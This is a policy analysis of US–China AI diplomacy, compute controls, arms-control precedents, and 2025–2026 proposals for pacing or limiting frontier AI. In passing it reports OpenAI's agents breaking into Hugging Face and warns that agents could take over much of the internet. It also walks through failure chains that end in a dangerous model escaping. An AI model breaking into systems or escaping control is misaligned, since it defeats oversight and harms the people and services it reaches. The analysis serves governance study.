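He had been firmer in September. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year. He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," which is an objection to inspection as well as to limits.

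Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi did not go that far in public and spoke about developing AI for good under human control. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the Chinese leadership, like Trump, had at first criticised the idea of restricting development.

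They gave opposite reasons. Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development, Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused him of spreading fear to help the United States.

### Who would gain from a limit?

Both suspicions are reasonable, because some limits would favour the United States and others would favour China. The largest known American training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known Chinese runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about one twenty-fifth as much.

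If an agency let every developer double the size of its largest training run each year, after three years the American limit would be 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the Chinese limit 1.6 × 10²⁶, so the gap would still be 25-fold. OpenAI's 2023 suggestion of a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability could have a similar effect, depending on whether the limit applied to each developer or to the frontier as a whole.

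Now suppose that the agency set the same ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for everyone. American developers would have to stop there, while Chinese developers could keep growing. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI has found at the frontier, they would reach the ceiling in two years:

2 × 10²⁵ × 5 × 5 = 5 × 10²⁶

Washington would see a shared ceiling on the size of training runs as giving up its lead. Beijing would see it as fair only if Chinese developers could get enough chips to train at the ceiling, which would take about 145,000 H100s for 100 days. If the United States kept restricting chips, many Chinese developers could not reach the ceiling, even though the same limit would apply to both countries.

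Two premises of an agency conflict here. Inspectors need a chip supply they can trace from a few factories, and the United States has used its influence over that supply to hold China back. China therefore has reason to suspect that an agency built on the same controls would make its disadvantage permanent.

On November 16 the Commerce Department issued its rule against remote access to advanced chips, which took effect the day Trump met Xi. Bessent leads the dialogue with China, yet his own department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule.

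Chip controls could also give China a reason to join, if joining ended them. Hatz described O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which participating countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict essential inputs to countries that stay outside. The current American controls include no offer to lift them if China accepts such rules. An offer would also work only if China still wanted American chips enough to accept, and Bessent has complained of a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips.

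He thought China was probably many years behind in that effort. If it catches up, it may be more willing to negotiate, since an agreement would no longer depend on American chips. But inspectors would have to count processors made in Chinese factories, which only China could let them enter. Compute may therefore be easiest to track while China has the least reason to agree.

### Why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan

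The United States faced a similar problem in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control uranium and other raw materials and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the system of control was working. Under the plan, no country could use a veto to escape punishment for a breach.

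The order of these steps was crucial because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the United States still had both the weapons and the knowledge of how to make them. Soviet diplomats proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy the weapons. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded from the Soviet fear of lasting American dominance that a rival will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

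The precedent is less clear than that. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose history of the plan Hatz reviewed, also blamed growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, which it tested in 1949, and Stalin might have refused even a plan that treated both countries equally.

China is in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was in 1946. It already has developers close to the frontier, so an agency would not be asking it to give up a technology it had never had. But the order of steps would still be a problem if China had to declare its data centres before the United States relaxed any chip controls.

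### How START made inspection acceptable

Rivals can accept intrusive inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991, and it took effect in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up. It limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. The two sides exchanged detailed lists of their weapons and allowed twelve types of on-site inspection. Inspectors also watched the gates of missile factories, and the treaty barred both sides from hiding missiles from each other's satellites.

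New START, the successor treaty that took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia to each carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

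Some of these methods would suit AI hardware. Inspectors could compare a data centre's inventory with the chips in its racks without reading any model's parameters. They could also count chips as they left a factory, as inspectors once counted missiles. But many of the most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and neither START power had to rely on factories in territory claimed by the other.

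START covered objects that inspectors could count, whereas counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. A chip count would be enough to enforce a limit on the size of data centres, but enforcing a limit on training runs would require records or meters that governments do not yet have.

The political conditions were also different. Both sides had more warheads than the treaty allowed, so its equal limits required both to cut. Each could already destroy the other, and each had satellites that could find missile silos without the other's permission. Either side would have needed many secret missiles to gain an advantage by cheating, while a hidden AI cluster of a few thousand chips might be enough to train a dangerous model.

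The United States and the Soviet Union also took 25 years to get from a warning channel to on-site inspection. They set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and began inspecting each other's missile sites in 1988, under an earlier treaty on shorter-range weapons. Governments could move faster on AI because they have arms control treaties to copy, but open-weight developers currently need only months to match a frontier capability.

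START also had no international agency. The Americans and Russians inspected each other's sites. That model would be easier to reconcile with Washington's objection to global governance, but other countries would have no part in supervising systems that could harm them.

### Could they still agree?

One reason for hope is that an agreement would need very few governments. All 13 developers at or near the frontier are American or Chinese, so if the United States and China agreed on inspections, they could cover all 13 without first persuading other UN members.

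Shared fear might bring the two governments to that point. In September Trump refused to slow down, but in November he said the technology might be "too super". KJZZ linked this change in language to pressure at home, where technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. An AI system that attacked a hospital or a power grid could harm either country, and both governments have reason to keep such systems from criminals.

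A researcher at Tsinghua University, whose views AI Safety China summarised, called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic but favoured starting with narrow, shared risks. She suggested exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and incident communication, partly because one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for an attack. Officials who did this work for several years would learn how the other side tests models and might develop some of the trust that inspection needs.

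The same incidents also give reason to doubt that the two countries are moving towards joining an agency. Bessent cited cyberattacks that use "dangerous" Chinese models as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead. Fear of such attacks might lead to inspections, but it can also lead to faster development and tighter chip controls.

The closeness of the race also discourages both countries from joining. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. The United States therefore doesn't want to open its laboratories, and China doesn't want to stop. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could agree to.

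Neither government has yet agreed to anything that would require it to delay a model, reveal a training run or give up a chip. The progress also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and the fate of the Geneva channel shows what can happen when a leader leaves office.

The United States and China will probably not accept inspections in the next few years. They are more likely to agree to incident warnings, which both governments have already accepted in principle and which would not require either to slow its AI development. A serious accident could quickly change this assessment.

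| What to watch | Sign that buy-in is growing | Sign that it has stalled |
|---|---|---|
| The "joint guardrails" | Both publish the same text, with duties for each side | Each publishes its own description |
| The incident channel | A government reports its own developer's accident before the press does | It uses the channel only for accusations or public news |
| Testing | Each side tests a model from the other | Officials exchange general principles |
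| Chip controls | Washington offers access in return for declared data centres | Controls tighten whatever China does |
| The next serious incident | The governments investigate together | Each cites it as a reason to get ahead |
| A change of leader | Talks continue on schedule | Talks lapse, as they did after Geneva |

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, which gives them an early chance to put the guardrails in writing. A small reciprocal inspection, in which each country let the other count the chips in one large commercial data centre, would be better evidence of movement towards joining than any text. The visits would reveal little about either side's models, but both governments would have accepted for the first time that a rival may check what they declare.

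## Do the proposals of 2025 and 2026 rest on the same premises?

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 rest only partly on the same premises as earlier ones. Nearly all still assume that frontier developers are few and identifiable, but they disagree about whether governments must control chips, how quickly capabilities spread and when China has to take part. Most also add an assumption that the proposals of 2023 did not need.

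Six designs cover most of the proposals. The research organisation MIRI has drafted a treaty to stop AI from becoming more capable. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a slower pace of development, with outside evaluators working inside AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly still favours a body like the IAEA, while his company has proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The fifth is modelled on ICAO, with common standards and incident reports. The sixth is to invest in defence, on the assumption that dangerous capabilities will spread.

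| Design | Few, identifiable developers | Controllable compute | Slow diffusion | United States and China taking part | New assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Kept | Kept | Dropped: bans dangerous training instead | Needed from the start | Governments can restrict research and check that it has stopped |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Kept | Kept, mainly to slow China | Kept: the American lead must last | Sought, but not needed at the start | Evaluators inside a company can see enough to judge it |
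| Altman's IAEA-like body | Kept | Kept | Kept | Needed | None reported |
| Perplexity limits | Kept | Dropped as the measure | Kept | Not addressed | Developers will share comparable scores |
| Common standards and incident reports | Helpful | Helpful | Partly kept | Not needed at the start | Governments will report their own companies' failures |
| Defence first | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Defenders can prepare before attackers catch up |

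### A treaty that restricts research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until someone could show how to build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models.

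The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would have covered DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10²⁴. Very small developers could reach the lower threshold, since one server with eight H100s would take 36 days at the speeds assumed earlier for Meta's cluster. Governments would therefore have to locate existing chips, move them into monitored data centres and track new ones from the factory.

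Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the same ban threshold for MAGIC in 2023 and expected to lower it as training became more efficient. The MIRI draft tries to stop the efficiency gains, so it would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Governments would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

This is much harder to verify than a chip count, because a researcher can have an idea anywhere and write it down with little equipment. Barnett, who helped to write the treaty, acknowledged that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, but replied that few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. That is a reasonable answer for now, but it becomes weaker as AI systems do more of the research.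 Their work had already begun to speed up progress by the summer of 2026, as Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

The treaty also depends on the great powers more than any 2023 proposal did. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and others could join later. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would impose sanctions and visa bans on countries that refused to join, and disrupt their projects if necessary.

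Scher and colleagues conceded that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They also listed its drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead in AI, of some useful capabilities and possibly of the secrecy of sensitive information. They thought these losses worth accepting because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and they wanted a text ready in case governments came to share that view. A government that thinks the chance is far smaller has little reason to accept the treaty, however well its verification works.

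### How one failure leads to another

In his 2026 paper, Barnett asked how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He works at MIRI and favours restraint, so he chose his list of dangers with a halt in mind. It has 15 possible failures in four groups:

- governments can't track or monitor the hardware;
- compute thresholds stop separating dangerous training from safe training;
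- someone develops or releases a catastrophically dangerous model;
- restraint becomes politically too difficult.

"Catastrophically dangerous" here covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to build a model that would, and models that someone could modify to do either.

Barnett then made a table with all 15 failures down the side and across the top. In each cell he marked whether the first failure may directly cause the second, worsen its effects, or do neither. He also judged how hard each failure would be to reverse. One chain of direct causes runs from diplomacy to the release of a dangerous model:

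| Step | Failure | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States refuse international verification | Yes |
| 2 | Restrictions on research fail | With difficulty |
| 3 | Training methods keep improving | Almost impossible |
| 4 | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| 5 | The model gets out | Almost impossible |

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop research on better training methods, but one won't let inspectors into its research institutes. The other can't tell whether the research has stopped, so it has reason to continue its own. Methods improve until a cluster too small for anyone to monitor can train a dangerous model. Someone trains one, and its weights spread because a thief copies them or the developer publishes them.

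According to Barnett, the fourth step in the chain also worsens the second, because a model that can do AI research makes restrictions on human researchers much less useful. Training methods would then improve faster, and the next dangerous model would need even less compute.

The refusal in step 1 is the only failure in this chain that governments could easily reverse, which makes it the best place to intervene. It is also easy to bring about, because eight of the other 14 failures can cause it or make it worse. For example, if developers find ways to defeat the monitoring of chips, each government will want more intrusive checks on the other. As a last resort, governments might have to switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would end the economic benefits of their existing models.

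The table contains no probabilities, so it can't show which chain is most likely. Some links in the chains also matter less to an agency with smaller ambitions. Barnett noted that comprehensive monitoring may be of little use to governments that rely on legal liability or on companies' own reports.

A sceptic could object that Barnett's argument would justify acting early at any time. He admitted that nobody knows where the points of no return are, or how to measure whether a model has passed one. If no evidence can show that there is still time, the case for urgency can't be disproved. Barnett answers that the steps he wants now would impose relatively little burden. They include tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, and exchanging information with China about data centres and capabilities. This is persuasive for tracking and diplomacy, which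 leave governments free to change their minds. It is less persuasive for his suggestion that governments limit how many chips small buyers can purchase and have them rent from large cloud companies instead, since that would make those buyers dependent on a few suppliers.

### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace because AI systems were helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

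Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

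Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and OpenAI followed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require every frontier company to take that step. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work.

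Amodei has also changed his mind about how to decide which models to restrict. In June he wanted mandatory tests for models above a compute threshold, as *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) reported. By November he preferred to block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A government agency would set the thresholds, and he did not propose specific ones himself.

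Amodei still relies on the control of compute, but for a different purpose. He wants to keep American export controls and limit China's remote access to data centres, so that American companies can slow down without being overtaken. Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models" and credits the export controls with preserving the democracies' lead.

The most serious criticism is that this would not gain enough time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, an international agreement would probably be necessary. Scher and colleagues estimate the lead at six months, so two 90-day waiting periods would use it up if Chinese developers didn't wait too. The real delay might be smaller,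 because developers could do other work in the meantime, but a plan for several generations of models could not rely on the lead alone.

Amodei replies that even one or two extra years spent making models safer could greatly reduce the danger. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race. The two disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. Nobody has done it, so neither can prove his estimate. If Lifland is right, Amodei's third step matters most, and Amodei's support for export controls makes that step harder.

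Evaluators also need enough access to do their job. The commentator thezvi reported in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies had let evaluators in but had not shown them everything an employee would see, to protect intellectual property. If American evaluators can't get full access from companies that let them in voluntarily, foreign inspectors would find it even harder to get.

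David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, had a different objection, calling the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argued that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, which answers much of the complaint about cost but leaves the small models unsupervised. Safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and customise.

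### The body Altman reportedly prefers

In October 2026, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three possible futures for superintelligence, according to Correio do Estado, which relayed a report by The Information. One was his original idea, an international body modelled on the IAEA that could set safety standards and carry out inspections. Another was a joint organisation of the leading laboratories, like the European physics centre CERN. In the third, one company would build an AI system able to improve itself and use its lead to stop everyone else from catching up. Altman called the third "terrible" and seemed to favour the first.

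The account comes from unnamed people familiar with a private conversation, so it is weak evidence of what Altman would propose in public. Nothing in it suggests that he has revised the premises of OpenAI's 2023 statement, although open-weight developers have since come within months of the frontier and the American government has rejected global governance of AI. He would presumably argue that the other two futures are worse. A joint laboratory would need fierce competitors to merge their most valuable work, and a single dominant company would answer to nobody. But this comparison leaves out national regulation and a direct agreement between the United States and China, both of which would be easier to start than an international inspectorate.

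### OpenAI's limits based on perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a new way to measure progress. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asked developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

The score describes the base model, the version that comes out of pre-training. To find it, the developer gives that model text it has not seen. At each point the model assigns a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. The score is:

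log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI published its own scores for the first time, measured on a private sample of its code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that solved open problems in mathematics about 0.76. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the right token a geometric mean probability of 37 per cent, and 0.76 means 47 per cent.

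This approach avoids several faults of a compute threshold. When a developer finds a better training method, the same compute produces a lower score, so the efficiency gain counts towards the limit. It also makes no difference whether the developer trained the model in one data centre or 50, or on unrecorded chips.

Perplexity is harder than compute for inspectors to check from outside, however. They can estimate a developer's compute by counting chips or measuring power, but they can learn a model's perplexity score only by testing the model or trusting the developer. Using perplexity therefore relies on an assumption about access to models instead of one about hardware. Outsiders can test an open-weight model themselves, but only after its developer has published the base version.

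Comparing laboratories is difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total error of 80 on the same passage. If the first model's system divides the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 80 ÷ 100 = 0.8. If the second's divides it into 80 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 80 ÷ 80 = 1.0, which makes it look much worse even though it predicts the passage equally well.

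Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's token system and test text, and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested other laboratories might report the error per byte of text instead. A passage contains the same number of bytes however a model divides it, so both models in the example would get the same score.

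The choice of test text would still matter. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* pointed out that laboratories train on different mixtures of data, so a model that has seen more code would do better on a test made of code. An agency would need to use a broader test and keep it secret.

A larger weakness is that perplexity measures only pre-training. Pachocki acknowledged that letting a model reason at length makes it far more capable without improving its score. In OpenAI's own data, as thezvi observed, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's score, the limit would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to GPT-5.2.

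Pachocki replies that developers should use other measurements too. This answers the objection in principle, but those measurements would have to detect the improvements that perplexity misses, and OpenAI has not said what they would be. A single limit is also hard to set because nobody knows the lowest score a model can reach. Near that minimum, a small improvement in the score would mean a large gain in ability.

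A score also cannot show in advance what a model will be able to do. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. A limit could still be useful as a point at which to stop and test, as long as developers respected it.

OpenAI has not named a limit, a verifier or an enforcer. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the range of 0.68 to 0.7 is Pachocki's forecast and that he set neither a first limit nor a date for one. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times), citing Reuters, adds that he had not specified the safety milestone that would allow developers to go further, how to measure it or who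 would check it.

At the end of November OpenAI published a broader statement, but it did not fill these gaps. It proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and said that the first decision to go further should depend on how well developers can monitor their models. OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals were equally careful. A company in that position might want shared limits, but without a verifier those limits would be fragile, because each company would still have to guess what the others were doing.

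### Common standards and incident reports

Governments could also follow ICAO and leave each country to supervise its own developers under common rules. Amodei's proposal from June, which he modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, would provide the national part of such a system. Independent testers would examine frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block an unsafe release. To make the system international, governments would have to agree on the tests and decide whether to accept one another's results.

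This design relies more on governments' honesty than an inspectorate would, because each would have to report accidents that embarrass its own leading companies.

Political support so far is for something vaguer. According to Ya Libnan, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis has backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Regulators can't test a model against a principle that broad until they agree on what counts as control, for example that an operator can shut the model down at any time.

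Developers and regulators can learn a great deal from AI incidents that fall short of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, yet Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. An incident reporting system would spread such warnings across borders, and the United States and China have already agreed in principle to a channel for them. This is a good reason to build the system early, although it would help only with dangers that give some warning. Critics can point out that aviation's safety rules came from crashes, and that a report will come too late if the first serious AI accident is a catastrophe.

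### Preparing for capabilities to spread

Investing in defence does not depend on any of the four premises. If governments expect many people to have dangerous models, they can patch software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and prepare hospitals and power grids to recover from attacks. One country can do this without waiting for a treaty, and the work remains useful if a treaty later fails.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes this kind of preparation under the name "resilience". It recommends faster development of technologies that help society withstand disruption by AI and recover from it. It also recommends better verification, diplomacy and a longer American lead over China, so it proposes defence in addition to control.

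Defence relies on a new assumption, that protection can arrive before the attack. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that this is uncertain even in software, and it may be harder in biology. Scher and colleagues argued that humanity could not recover from losing control of a superintelligence, in which case no amount of preparation would be enough.

Supporters of defence can accept all of this and still want the investment. Even under a strict treaty, governments would still have to defend against the open-weight models already in circulation. Defence could also make an agreement less fragile, because one hidden project or leaked model would do less harm. The case is strongest for threats whose damage society can survive and repair, such as most cyberattacks, and much weaker for a pandemic or a superintelligence that nobody can control.
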